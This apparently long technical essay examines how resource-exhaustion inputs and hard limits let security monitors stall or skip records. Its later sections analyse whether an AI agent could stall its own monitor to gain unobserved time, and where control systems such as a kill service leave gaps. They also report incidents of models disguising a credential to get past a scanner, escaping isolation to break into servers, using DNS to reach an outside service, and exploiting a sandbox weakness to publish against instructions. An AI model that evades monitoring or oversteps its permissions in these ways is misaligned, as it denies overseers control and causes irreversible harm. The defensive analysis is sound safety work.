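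Other results were weaker. SlowFuzz found 20 collisions among 64 keys in PHP's hash table, but this took about 40 hours, and anyone who understands the hash function can produce collisions directly. The texts it found for 25 patterns from web application firewalls caused slowdowns of only 8% to 25%. A developer who gets such a result can't tell whether the patterns are safe or the fuzzer missed their worst cases.

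SlowFuzz also needs a programmer to write a small test program, called a harness, for each function. Blair and colleagues estimated that testing the same Java code with existing tools would have required about 400,000 harnesses. HotFuzz builds them automatically by constructing whatever objects each Java method accepts, but it ran only about 30% of the methods in Java's standard library and the popular add-on libraries.

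Blair and colleagues found that HotFuzz needed a time limit at every stage, because a single method could otherwise halt the entire test. When a method exceeds its limit, HotFuzz kills the process and saves the input. It then runs that input on an ordinary copy of Java to check that the test environment didn't cause the delay.

More recent tools combine fuzzing with analysis of the program's code. *PathFuzzing* (2025) adds symbolic execution, which works out the conditions an input must meet to follow a given path through the program. It reports satisfactory results for most of the programs tested and some advantages over either technique alone.

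In *ShadowProbe*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for hidden work in operations that seem to take little computation. For example, a loop might repeatedly remove the first character of a text until no characters of a certain kind are left. Python can't change a text in place, so each removal copies everything that remains. For a text of 100,000 characters, the loop may copy about five billion characters in total.

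ShadowProbe first searches the source code for suspicious loops, recursion and library calls. A large language model then writes a program that generates potentially slow inputs of any requested size. ShadowProbe runs the function on these inputs and measures how running time grows with input size. In a test on Python's email module, which contained 69 known faulty functions among 281 candidates, ShadowProbe found 49 of the faulty functions with these measurements but only five without them. It also wrongly flagged 27 functions. HypoFuzz, a fuzzer that the team adapted to look for long running times, found five and raised no false alarms.

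The team then examined five large projects, including Python, Java and vLLM, a program for running language models. They reported 162 previously unknown faults, 112 of them in Python. The projects' developers have confirmed 84 and fixed 41. The faults were concentrated in code that parses or processes text. Monitors use such code heavily, but a sender can't necessarily trigger every fault. For example, one fault dating from 2013 causes exponential running time on a certain arrangement of classes, but classes are part of a program's own code, so telemetry wouldn't normally contain them.

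The language model costs about $0.006 per function tested, so attackers can afford such searches as easily as developers can. Since ShadowProbe missed 20 of the 69 faults in the email module, developers also need to test whether their containment works on inputs they haven't found. Tika's mock parser lets them do this by simulating an infinite loop, exhausted memory, a very long parse or enormous output on demand.

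## What hard limits cost

A hard limit ends a stall by making the monitor stop examining a record before it has finished. The unread part may be harmless, or it may contain what the operator wanted to detect. The operator has to decide in advance how to handle such records, and every option has a drawback.

| Choice at the limit | What happens to the record | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
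| Skip it | It passes as if the monitor had found nothing | Any alert that the unread part would have raised |
| Block it | The record, or the action it belongs to, goes no further | Legitimate records and the work that depends on them |
| Examine a part | The monitor checks what fits within the limit and lets the rest through | Alerts from the remainder |
| Set it aside | A slower process or a person examines it later | Promptness, storage and somebody's time |

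Only an inline monitor can block an action. A passive monitor can refuse a record, but the action has already happened, so refusing the record or skipping it makes no difference to the action. An inline monitor that sets a record aside must still either hold the action or let it proceed in the meantime.

### Files that are too large to scan

The antivirus program ClamAV skips by default. ClamAV's *clamd.conf(5)*, the manual page for its daemon, lists these default limits.

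| Limit | Default | What goes unscanned |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one file | 100 MB | The whole file, if it is larger |
| Total data per scan, including extracted files | 400 MB | Everything after the first 400 MB |
| Archives inside archives | 17 levels | Deeper levels |
| Files in one container | 10,000 | The remaining files |
| Time per scan | 2 minutes | Whatever the scan has not reached |

When a file exceeds a size limit, ClamAV stops scanning and reports the file as "OK", according to a packaging note in Open Build Service's *clamav-document-maxsize.patch*. A clean file that ClamAV has scanned completely gets the same verdict. The AlertExceedsMax option makes ClamAV report "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded" instead, but it is off by default.

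Leaving the option off prevents a mail server that rejects everything ClamAV flags from rejecting harmless large archives. When the option is on, ClamAV presents the warning as if it were the name of a virus, and its scan summary counts the file as infected.

ClamAV's limit on total data scanned counts an archive together with everything extracted from it. Five 90 MB files pass when scanned separately, but in one archive they add up to at least 450 MB, which exceeds the limit, so ClamAV leaves some data unscanned. In 2021, a ClamAV user named Allan complained that a zip archive hit a limit although the extracted files did not. He believed his limits were far above anything in the archive, and he wanted every file scanned rather than a warning.

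The warnings also don't always identify which limit needs adjusting. In December 2025, a user whose scan had hit the two-minute limit received a warning about size. In *A MAJOR problem with "remote" scanning using ClamAV*, ClamAV developer Snyder explained that a scan can trigger several warnings but ClamAV reports only one. She thought a mode for listing all matches would show both warnings.

Some storage systems hold a file until an antivirus program has checked it. An operator of NetApp's ONTAP system can make scanning mandatory, which blocks files that can't be scanned. The system still releases files above a maximum size without a scan, so that very large files remain usable. The default maximum is 2 GB, according to NetApp's *Can the file support bypassing virus scan if the maximum file size is exceeded*.

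### The part of a web request that a firewall reads

AWS WAF, Amazon's web application firewall, examines only the beginning of a large request. The limit is 8 KB of the request's body for some services and 16 KB by default for others, where customers can raise it to 64 KB in steps of 16 KB. When a rule covers all headers, the firewall examines at most the first 200 and misses the rest.

Each rule has a setting for oversize requests:

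- **Continue** applies the rule to the part within the limit.
- **Match** treats the request as if it had matched the rule, without examining it.
- **No match** treats it as if it had not matched, and goes on to the other rules.

The AWS web console requires customers to choose how the firewall handles request bodies over its size limit. Outside the console, the default is Continue, which inspects only the part of the body within the limit. If the firewall then allows the request, AWS forwards all of it. With an 8 KB limit, the last 808 bytes of a 9,000-byte body would pass through unexamined.

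A rule that combines Match with blocking lets nothing through unexamined, but it rejects every oversize request, including photo uploads. AWS recommends explicitly allowing the large requests a site needs and blocking the rest, and acknowledges that the firewall can't fully inspect the ones it allows. AWS's ready-made core rules block request bodies over 8 KB. A customer can have the size rule label these requests instead, and a later rule can then decide which to accept, such as only those sent to the address where users upload photos.

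Reading more of each request costs money. AWS (2024) raised the default limit from 8 KB to 16 KB for several services at no extra charge, but AWS's *Body*, a reference page for programmers, mentions additional processing fees for higher limits.

### Slow packets and slow rules

Cisco's firewalls use the network monitor Snort and can limit the time it spends on each packet. Cisco's *Packet latency thresholding* describes a timer that starts when Snort begins decoding a packet. Snort checks the timer after decoding and after each rule. If the time is up, it applies no further rules to that packet. Alerts from earlier rules still stand, but Cisco warns that uninspected packets could contain attacks.

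Snort checks the timer only between steps, so a rule that takes three seconds runs for all three before Snort stops. The limit works better against many rules that each take a little too long.

Snort has a separate time limit for rules. Cisco's *Rule latency thresholding* gives an example in which the limit is 1,000 microseconds and a group of rules takes 1,100 microseconds on each of five packets in a row. Snort then suspends the whole group for a set time. If the group had stayed within the limit on any of the five packets, the count of consecutive violations would have gone back to zero.

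Stopping work on a packet leaves only that packet partly examined, but suspending a group of rules affects all traffic. If 1,000 packets a second would normally go through those rules, a ten-second suspension leaves 10,000 packets unchecked by them. Cisco presents suspension partly as a remedy for hastily written, largely untested rules, and it makes good sense for those. For example, the rule that brought down Cloudflare's network in 2019 was slow on ordinary traffic, so running it on more packets would only have prolonged the outage.

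Snort can report when it suspends rules and when it restores them, but according to Cisco's *Rule latency thresholding notes*, these reports are themselves rules that the operator can enable. Cisco's manuals differ on whether the packet limit is on by default. The *Packet latency thresholding notes* describe it as disabled, but according to *Latency-Based Performance Settings*, the latest rule update sets both limits based on the chosen security level. An operator should therefore check the settings on the installed firewall.

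### Dropped and ignored connections in Suricata

Suricata's *Exception Policies* lists several settings for what the network monitor does when it reaches a memory limit or a parser fails. Suricata can drop one packet or the whole connection. It can let the connection through without applying rules but continue to parse and log it, which at least leaves a record for investigators. Or it can bypass the connection, which ends parsing too.

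An inline Suricata usually drops the connection by default, or only the packet if it can't drop the connection. A passive one ignores the policies because it can't control the traffic. Before version 7, Suricata also ignored them by default when inline.

Suricata records the policy it applied in the connection's log entry and counts each kind of exception. It keeps no counts if every policy is off, as in a passive installation with default settings, so the operator has less warning that memory limits are affecting detection.

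After a restart, inline and passive Suricata have very different defaults for connections that were already open. Suricata calls these connections "midstream" because it did not see them begin. The operator can tell Suricata to pick them up and examine them from that point. Without this setting, an inline Suricata drops them by default, and users have to reconnect. A passive one neither tracks them nor applies its rules to them, so an hour-long transfer could continue unexamined for most of an hour after a 20-second restart.

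A limit meant to drop only one packet can also end the whole connection. The missing packet can make Suricata treat the rest of the connection as midstream and apply the midstream policy to it.

### Queries that osquery suspends

Administrators use osquery, an open-source monitoring program, to run scheduled queries on their machines, such as one that lists every running process. Because osquery runs on the machine it monitors, its limits mainly protect that machine's ordinary work.

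A separate watchdog process restarts the osquery worker if it uses more than 200 MB of memory, or more than 10% of the machine's processor time for 12 seconds, according to osquery's *Command-line flags*. A stricter setting halves all three values. On a machine with eight cores, the default 10% over a three-second check is 2.4 seconds of processor time. The watchdog normally waits 60 seconds after starting before it enforces these limits, so that osquery can do heavy work such as forwarding saved logs.

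By default, osquery also removes the interrupted query from its schedule for a day. This keeps osquery from crashing repeatedly on the same query, according to slides by thezachw. The operator loses that day's results from the query, about 24 sets if it runs hourly. Administrators can exempt an important query from suspension, but the watchdog still stops the worker whenever it exceeds a limit.

These limits have at times been too tight for ordinary monitoring. Trail of Bits' *What are the current pain points of osquery?* (2017) reports on interviews with osquery users at five technology companies. Well-formed queries about audit events often exceeded the watchdog's default limits, so users turned the watchdog off to avoid missing essential data. The same users complained about badly written queries that slowed their machines or filled the logs and overwrote other events, which are problems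 that limits are meant to prevent.

Limits that are too loose can lead to a larger gap in monitoring than strict ones. In March 2019, osquery was using a lot of processor time across GitLab's servers. According to the timeline in GitLab's *osqueryd consuming too many resources in production*, engineers stopped it in production on 29 March and began deploying a new version about four and a half days later, on 3 April. Suspending one query for a day would have left a much smaller gap.

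Velociraptor, a program that collects evidence from many machines, cancels a collection after ten minutes by default, but an investigator can run it again with a longer limit, according to its *Limiting resource usage* documentation. Rerunning works well when the evidence is still on the machine, but it can't recover a network packet that nobody stored.

### Overhead and spare capacity

Some defences against one kind of input, such as memoization in Snort or a secret seed for a hash table, add almost no overhead. General limits add more because the monitor incurs that overhead on every ordinary record.

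osquery's manual gives two examples of trading speed for a lighter load. A pause of 200 milliseconds between table lookups reduces processor use by 5% but makes a query take about 20% longer. A pause of 20 milliseconds between files, when osquery computes their fingerprints, adds about 50% to the time for 150 files.

A small overhead can use up much of a monitor's spare capacity. The table shows what happens to the earlier monitor, which receives 1,000 records a second and can examine 1,200, if counting instructions or copying data between processes makes each record take longer. The figures in the last column apply if the buffer is large enough to avoid losses.

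| Extra time per record | Capacity (records a second) | Spare capacity | Time to catch up after a 60-second stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 5% | 1,143 | 143 | 7 minutes |
| 10% | 1,091 | 91 | 11 minutes |
| 20% | 1,000 | 0 | Never, unless traffic falls |

An operator who adds metering to this monitor may therefore also need to add a fifth worker, which would bring even the slowest version up to 1,250 records a second.

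The overhead of running separate processes depends mostly on how often the monitor starts them. If a start takes 0.1 seconds, starting a new process for each of 1,000 records a second would occupy 100 workers full-time. If each worker instead handles 10,000 records before the monitor replaces it, startup adds 10 microseconds per record, about 0.3% of the 3.3 milliseconds that an ordinary record takes.

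Spare capacity for hostile records is more expensive. With a half-second limit, each hostile record takes up as much of a worker's time as 180 ordinary ones. To handle five of them a second, the monitor needs capacity for 1,000 + 5 × 180 = 1,900 records a second, or seven workers instead of four. On an ordinary day, more than half of that capacity is idle.

The longest time to discovery that the Australian Signals Directorate mentions is 18 months. At 86 GB a day, keeping the raw records that long would take about 47 TB. An operator who can't afford that could keep everything for a month, which takes 2.6 TB, and after that keep only the records that reached a limit.

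### Choosing a limit from ordinary records

A false stop occurs when a limit stops a harmless record. An operator can estimate how many false stops to expect by recording the size and processing time of ordinary records. Suppose the monitor receives 86.4 million records a day with the following distribution of sizes. The last column gives the longest delay one record could cause if some stage takes quadratic time and runs a billion steps a second.

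| Size limit | Ordinary records above it | False stops a day | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kB | 1 in 1,000 | 86,400 | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 kB | 1 in 100,000 | 864 | 10 seconds |
| 1 MB | 1 in 10 million | 9 | 17 minutes |
| 10 MB | 1 in a billion | One every 12 days | 28 hours |

No size limit works well alone here. The limit that keeps delays short stops far too many harmless records, and the limits that rarely stop harmless records permit very long delays. The operator chooses 100 kB and adds a time limit. Suppose the measured times for records up to 100 kB are as follows. The last column uses the four workers and 0.1-second restart from the previous section.

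| Time limit | Ordinary records that take longer | False stops a day | Costly records the monitor can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 in 10,000 | 8,640 | 3.3 a second |
| 0.5 seconds | 1 in a million | 86 | 1.1 a second |
| 2 seconds | 1 in 50 million | 2 | One every 3 seconds |

A limit of half a second seems a reasonable compromise. Together the two limits stop about 950 harmless records a day. A person spending a minute on each would need nearly 16 hours to review them, so the monitor should first retry them on a separate, slower worker that accepts up to 10 MB and allows 30 seconds.

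If the harmless records take two seconds on average, this second pass keeps the slow worker busy for about 32 minutes a day. A person then has almost nothing to read except one oversize record about every 12 days. But 2,880 hostile records a day, each using the full 30 seconds, would occupy the slow worker completely, so the operator needs an alarm on the length of the worker's queue.

A short sample gives little information about rare records. A week contains about 605 million records, so a limit that stops one in 50 million would stop about 12, enough for a rough estimate. If no record that week exceeds a higher limit, that limit could still stop as many as three a week on average, which is the upper end of the usual 95% range for a count of zero, assuming future records resemble past ones. A software update that makes one program write longer log lines can suddenly invalidate the estimate,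 so the operator should keep counting false stops after setting the limit.

Processing time also depends on how busy the machine is. If an overload makes everything take five times as long, a half-second limit stops any record that would normally need more than 0.1 seconds. In the example, false stops rise from about four an hour to 360. Load affects Cisco's time limits in this way because they measure elapsed time, though elapsed time reflects actual delay more accurately than processor time does.

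The operator should also leave a margin, because a program can exceed its limit before anything stops it. Splunk's *Limit search process memory usage* explains that Splunk, a widely used log search system, checks the memory of its searches only periodically, so a rapid spike can exceed the limit. The checks also stop if the component that makes them stalls. If checks are three seconds apart, a process that allocates 1 GB per second can reach 3 GB before the first check, whatever its limit.

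### Failing closed

An operator who can't accept any unexamined action can make the system fail closed. But then anyone whose data reaches the monitor, including every visitor to a public website, may be able to halt the watched system with one small record.

Even without an attack, if each of the 950 daily false stops in the example halted the whole system for five minutes, the halts would add up to 79 hours a day. A system that fails closed therefore has to stop something smaller, such as the action or connection the record belongs to, as Suricata does when it drops a connection. Most of the disruption then falls on whoever sent the record, unless senders can forge their identity and get somebody else's work held up.

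The argument for holding an action until the monitor has examined it is stronger when staff can't undo the action. If they can undo it, they can still repair most of the damage after a late alert. They can't do that if the action has deleted the only copy of a database, sent a payment that nobody can recall or published a secret. An outage caused by holding actions is expensive, but staff can see it and end it.

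Suppose a stopped record has a probability *p* of hiding a harmful action, which would cause an irreversible loss *H*, and holding the activity costs *D*. Holding it is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *H* > *D*.

If there are 950 false stops a day and one hostile record every ten days, *p* is about 1 in 9,500. Delaying one payment might cost $2, so the delay is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds about $19,000. Halting the whole system might cost $5,000, so a halt is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds about $47.5 million.

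If the second pass clears nearly all the harmless records but not the hostile one, about half of the remaining records are hostile, and even a $5,000 halt is worthwhile to prevent a loss above roughly $10,000. Reducing false stops therefore saves staff time and also makes failing closed affordable. The estimate of *p* is uncertain, though, because people who only want to cause an outage may start sending hostile records once they learn that the system halts.

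An operator can combine the two policies by letting reversible actions proceed while the monitor is behind and making irreversible ones wait. For example, a new version of a file can be saved immediately, but deleting the backups has to wait. Whatever enforces this has to recognise an irreversible action without relying on the record that the monitor failed to parse. A payment program can do this easily because it sends the money itself.

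Waiting can be unsafe. Abruptly halting a system that controls a furnace, for example, could do permanent damage, so the operator needs to define a safe state for it first. Staff also need a way to release held actions when the monitor can't recover. They should practise it, since Cloudflare's engineers lost time in 2019 on a bypass they rarely used. If harmless records trigger too many halts, staff may disable the mechanism, as osquery's users did with its watchdog.

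## Could a watched AI system gain unobserved time this way?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Its operator usually records what it writes and does, and a monitor reads those records. The agent therefore supplies telemetry, much as a website visitor does, and could in principle stall its monitor with a decompression bomb or a deeply nested document. Whether it would gain unobserved time depends on how the operator built the monitor and who is paying attention to it.

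### Five conditions

All five conditions in the table have to hold at once.

| Condition | When it holds | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent influences data that the monitor parses | Nearly always | Fixed-format records written by a program outside the agent's control, which help only in part |
| A costly processing step has no effective limit | Depends on the software and its settings | Limits on output, depth, memory and time |
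| One record can delay others | In simple designs with one queue | Separate workers that the receiver can kill |
| The agent can keep acting during the stall | With passive monitors and inline ones that fail open | Permission to act that expires when the monitor falls behind |
| Nobody notices the stall or reviews the backlog in time | Depends on alarms and staff | A watchdog on another machine and raw copies of every record |

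The operator can rarely prevent the agent from influencing the data the monitor reads. A separate program can record the time and tool name for each call in a fixed format, but the monitor also has to read the command, which the agent wrote.

One reliable safeguard is enough to deny the agent any unobserved time. But installations that lack one safeguard are probably more likely to lack others, because a team that sets no limits on its parser may well have no watchdog either. Suppose each of the other four conditions holds in half of all installations. All four would hold together in one installation in 16 if they were independent, but in one in two if the same half had all four weaknesses.

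Limits also have to be connected to the agent's permission to act, because a monitor that abandons a record after half a second avoids a long stall but leaves the record unread. The program that runs the agent can label each record with the session it came from, which is an advantage over monitoring a public network, where senders can forge their addresses. When a record reaches a limit, the operator can pause that session and let the others continue.

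### Which parts of an AI monitor are exposed

Developers now use language models to monitor other language models, and long records alone can slow these monitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done in a session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps, each of which adds 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to the record, for a total of one million. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every step reads about a billion tokens. If it rereads only after every 100 steps, it reads 10.5 million, but the first step in each group of 100 isn't reviewed until the agent has taken 99 more. The monitor can reduce the work by keeping a summary or reusing earlier calculations.

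OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the company's monitoring into four layers, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains them in more detail. The last column of the table is inferred from what each layer reads.

| Layer | What it examines | Likely exposure to costly input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's internal activity | Low, since the work per token is roughly fixed |
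| Reviewing model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Long text |
| Investigating agent | The full history; it can also run code in isolation | Long text and any files it opens |
| Automated investigation | The transcript, compared with network logs and other telemetry | The faults of ordinary decompressors, parsers, tables and rules |

The later layers mostly receive cases that an earlier layer has flagged, so a record that is slow to process there would delay a case that already looked suspicious, along with anything behind it in the queue. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

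Probes work only while the model is generating text. If the agent starts a program that runs by itself for an hour, the probes have nothing to examine during that hour, and the operator depends on ordinary telemetry.

### Accidents, hostile data and deliberate acts

A coding agent looking for a fault might print a 2 GB log file with one short command. At about four characters per token, that is 500 million tokens, which a monitoring model would need more than eight hours to read at a million tokens a minute. If nothing limits how much output the monitor has to read, the agent has stalled it by accident.

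OpenAI describes a related near-accident with a model it was using internally. Many of the model's file searches had stuck, and every command it issued hung. It then tried to kill every process it had permission to kill in that environment. The command timed out, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity. If the command had worked, it could also have killed any monitoring program the model had permission to stop. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the model was trying to escape monitoring, but the incident is a good reason to run the monitor under a separate account, and preferably on another machine.

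An agent can also pass on someone else's hostile data. It might download an archive that a website's owner designed to overload scanners. If the telemetry includes a copy, the monitor may try to unpack the archive even though the agent never opened it. The owner would benefit from a slow monitor if they had also hidden instructions on a page to mislead the agent, a technique called prompt injection. Attackers have used zip bombs to tie up antivirus software, so there is better evidence for this threat than for an agent doing the same on its own initiative.

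In a deliberate stall, the agent would overload the monitor so that the agent's other actions aren't examined in time. The monitor needs the same limits whether an overload is accidental, caused by hostile data, or deliberately caused by the agent, because its workload depends only on the data it receives. After an accident, the operator should change the logging, and if the data was hostile, look for its source. After a deliberate stall, the operator should stop the agent and re-examine its earlier work.

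To tell these cases apart, investigators can check who created the resource-intensive data, whether the agent tried again after a failure, and what else it did during the stall. They can also read its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task, where models sometimes state their intent openly. In another incident that OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked a model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model disguised a login credential and wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

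An AI system that stalls its monitor on purpose may not reveal this in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. The absence of a plan from the transcript is therefore only weak evidence that a stall was an accident.

### How closely developers monitor their own agents

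Until July 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use of its most capable models and their reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this left out some training and other runs in which models used tools. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was monitoring its most capable models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments with tools.

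Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, relies on later review for internal use. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use happens where it has monitoring, but it doesn't publish percentages. The table combines this account with OpenAI's posts.

| Setting | Coverage | Speed of response | Do actions wait for review? |
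|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training and evaluations with tools (August 2026) | All, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Target of 30 minutes for an alert, then up to 30 minutes for staff to clear the most serious ones | No, the activity continues until somebody pauses it |
| OpenAI, external use of Astra with tools (September 2026) | All | Classifiers stop suspect activity automatically | Only after such a stop |
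| Anthropic, internal use (July 2026) | Most high-risk use, with some traffic sampled at 0.2% | After the fact | No |

When the monitor pauses Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that tasks running through other channels, such as the API, stop instead. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Separately from these monitors, many AI assistants ask for the user's approval before taking a sensitive action.

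OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, though this varies widely between kinds of work. Reading everything twice, or holding every action until a large model has reviewed it, would require even more resources.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system in July and August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that an agent could postpone review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the faults they found. If traffic is steady, a 10% gap is equivalent to leaving 2.4 hours of traffic unreviewed every day, far more than a few short stalls would cause.

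Sampling leaves larger gaps. If an incident spans ten transcripts and the operator reviews a random 0.2% of all transcripts, the chance of reviewing at least one of the ten is about 2%. If the operator reviews 5%, the chance is about 40%.

Some of OpenAI's alerts reach staff only during working hours. A one-minute stall makes little difference to an alert that nobody will read until morning. The same stall matters much more where software stops suspect activity automatically, because the monitor's delay is then most of the total delay.

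### When the monitor stops but the agent does not

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a service that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Each job receives an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
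3. If a monitor decides that the job should end, it sends Control Room a termination request with that number.
4. Control Room refuses the job any further output.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores recent permissions in a cache instead of checking them every time. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time. If the targets from August still apply, an alert, a staff decision and the stop could together take 60 minutes and 35 seconds, enough for 727 actions.

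Control Room fails closed, meaning that the software rejects all requests for output if the service becomes unavailable. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already covered research on the most capable models in early November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

This protects against a failure of Control Room, but the monitor that sends the termination requests can fail separately. A stalled monitor sends no requests, so unless OpenAI has another rule for that case, nothing would prompt Control Room to withdraw the job's permission. Neither Raj nor The Insider mentions such a rule.

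A defender could close the gap by making permission depend on the monitor's progress. For example, Control Room could withdraw a job's permission once a record from that job has gone unexamined for 60 seconds. With the 35-second cache, the agent could then act for at most 95 seconds after that record arrived. The rule shouldn't apply when no records are waiting, or it would stop idle jobs. It also works best when applied to each job separately, so that one agent's huge log doesn't halt thousands of other agents.

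Stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop a program the agent has already started. The operator also has to suspend the environment where the program runs or cut off its network access.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning on their most capable models. Its guidelines call for live monitoring that can alert a person and automatically pause a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage.

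Such storage keeps the evidence intact, but it needs a quota for each agent. At 100 MB a second, a runaway log would fill a terabyte in less than three hours, and the operator might not be able to delete it.

### Evidence from incidents and tests

Four safety posts that OpenAI published between 20 July and 3 September 2026 report no case or test in which an AI system stalled a monitor with a resource-exhaustion input. Press accounts of OpenAI's monitoring, from Diario TI, Raj and The Insider, report none either. These sources are too few to show that it has never happened, and most of them rely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

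Developers may also not have checked whether their models overload monitors. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several kinds of failure that the company tested for in its GPT-6.2 models, including bypassing restrictions, misleading users and exceeding permissions. The list doesn't mention overloading a monitor, but one of the tests might cover it, since that test includes attacks on infrastructure outside an agent's task.

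The closest published test involved break-ins. OpenAI gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The instructions told the models to develop attacks, and OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards, so these figures don't describe normal use. They show that a model may target security infrastructure without being told to, and that this tendency can vary greatly between models.

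Researchers could run a similar test by giving an agent a difficult task while a simulated monitor with a known weakness watches it, and counting how often the agent overloads the monitor. They would need to interpret the results with caution, because OpenAI has found that models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently in one.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident showed that agents can take sustained, coordinated action without authorisation. But OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were not running in that evaluation, so the agents had no need to stall them.

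### Familiar faults and cheap remedies

A capable model probably needs little help to find an input that stalls a badly protected monitor, since descriptions of zip bombs, the billion laughs attack and hash flooding are easy to find. It may also be able to discover new faults. OpenAI believes that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. ShadowProbe already uses a language model to find slow code cheaply.

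Agents have also shown the persistence that such an attempt might require. The model that disguised a credential failed at first, then worked around the obstacle. OpenAI says earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

The usual remedies, however, take little effort compared with the rest of an AI developer's monitoring. A parser can count nested brackets with very little computation, and a receiver can kill a stuck worker after half a second. Since August, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's output. This rule is aimed at break-ins, but the isolation would also help contain a stall if each isolated program had limits on time and memory. Developers can also use capable models to search for inputs that slow their monitors, much as OpenAI already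 has its strongest models try to break out of its training environment.

A stall is also easy to notice. The backlog grows, a watchdog can raise an alarm, and the stored record shows which session caused the stall. The agent may not know which parser the monitor uses or how that parser is configured. If the monitor is behind a one-way link, the agent also can't see whether the input worked. An agent that misjudges any of this draws attention to itself without gaining unobserved time.

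An agent that wanted to avoid review might also find an easier way, such as using a channel that nobody monitors. A developer that already has limits, separate workers and a watchdog in place is therefore likely to prevent more unobserved time by closing the remaining gaps in coverage than by doing more work on parsers. A developer that passes agents' files to a general-purpose scanner with default settings faces a realistic danger of a stall, even if only by accident.

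### Late review and actions that nobody can undo

If the operator has kept raw records, investigators can reconstruct what happened during a stall, though this can take a lot of work. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to read them, and OpenAI had to raise METR's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators also worried that the AI's answers might be unreliable.

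Late review is useful when an incident develops slowly. OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its newer monitors running. Diario TI reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A five-minute stall would have used less than 0.3% of those 30 hours. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

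Other actions are over almost at once. In September, a model in training used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That was quick enough to stop further contact, but OpenAI could no longer control anything the model had already sent.

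Examining the record of an irreversible action, even immediately afterward, only lets the operator learn what happened and limit further harm. Irreversible actions therefore have to wait for the monitor, even when it stalls.

A harmless case shows how quickly publication becomes permanent. OpenAI had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions said to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted its contest method on GitHub. A monitor that fell several minutes behind during that hour could still have raised the alarm before the model posted. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries cited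 it.
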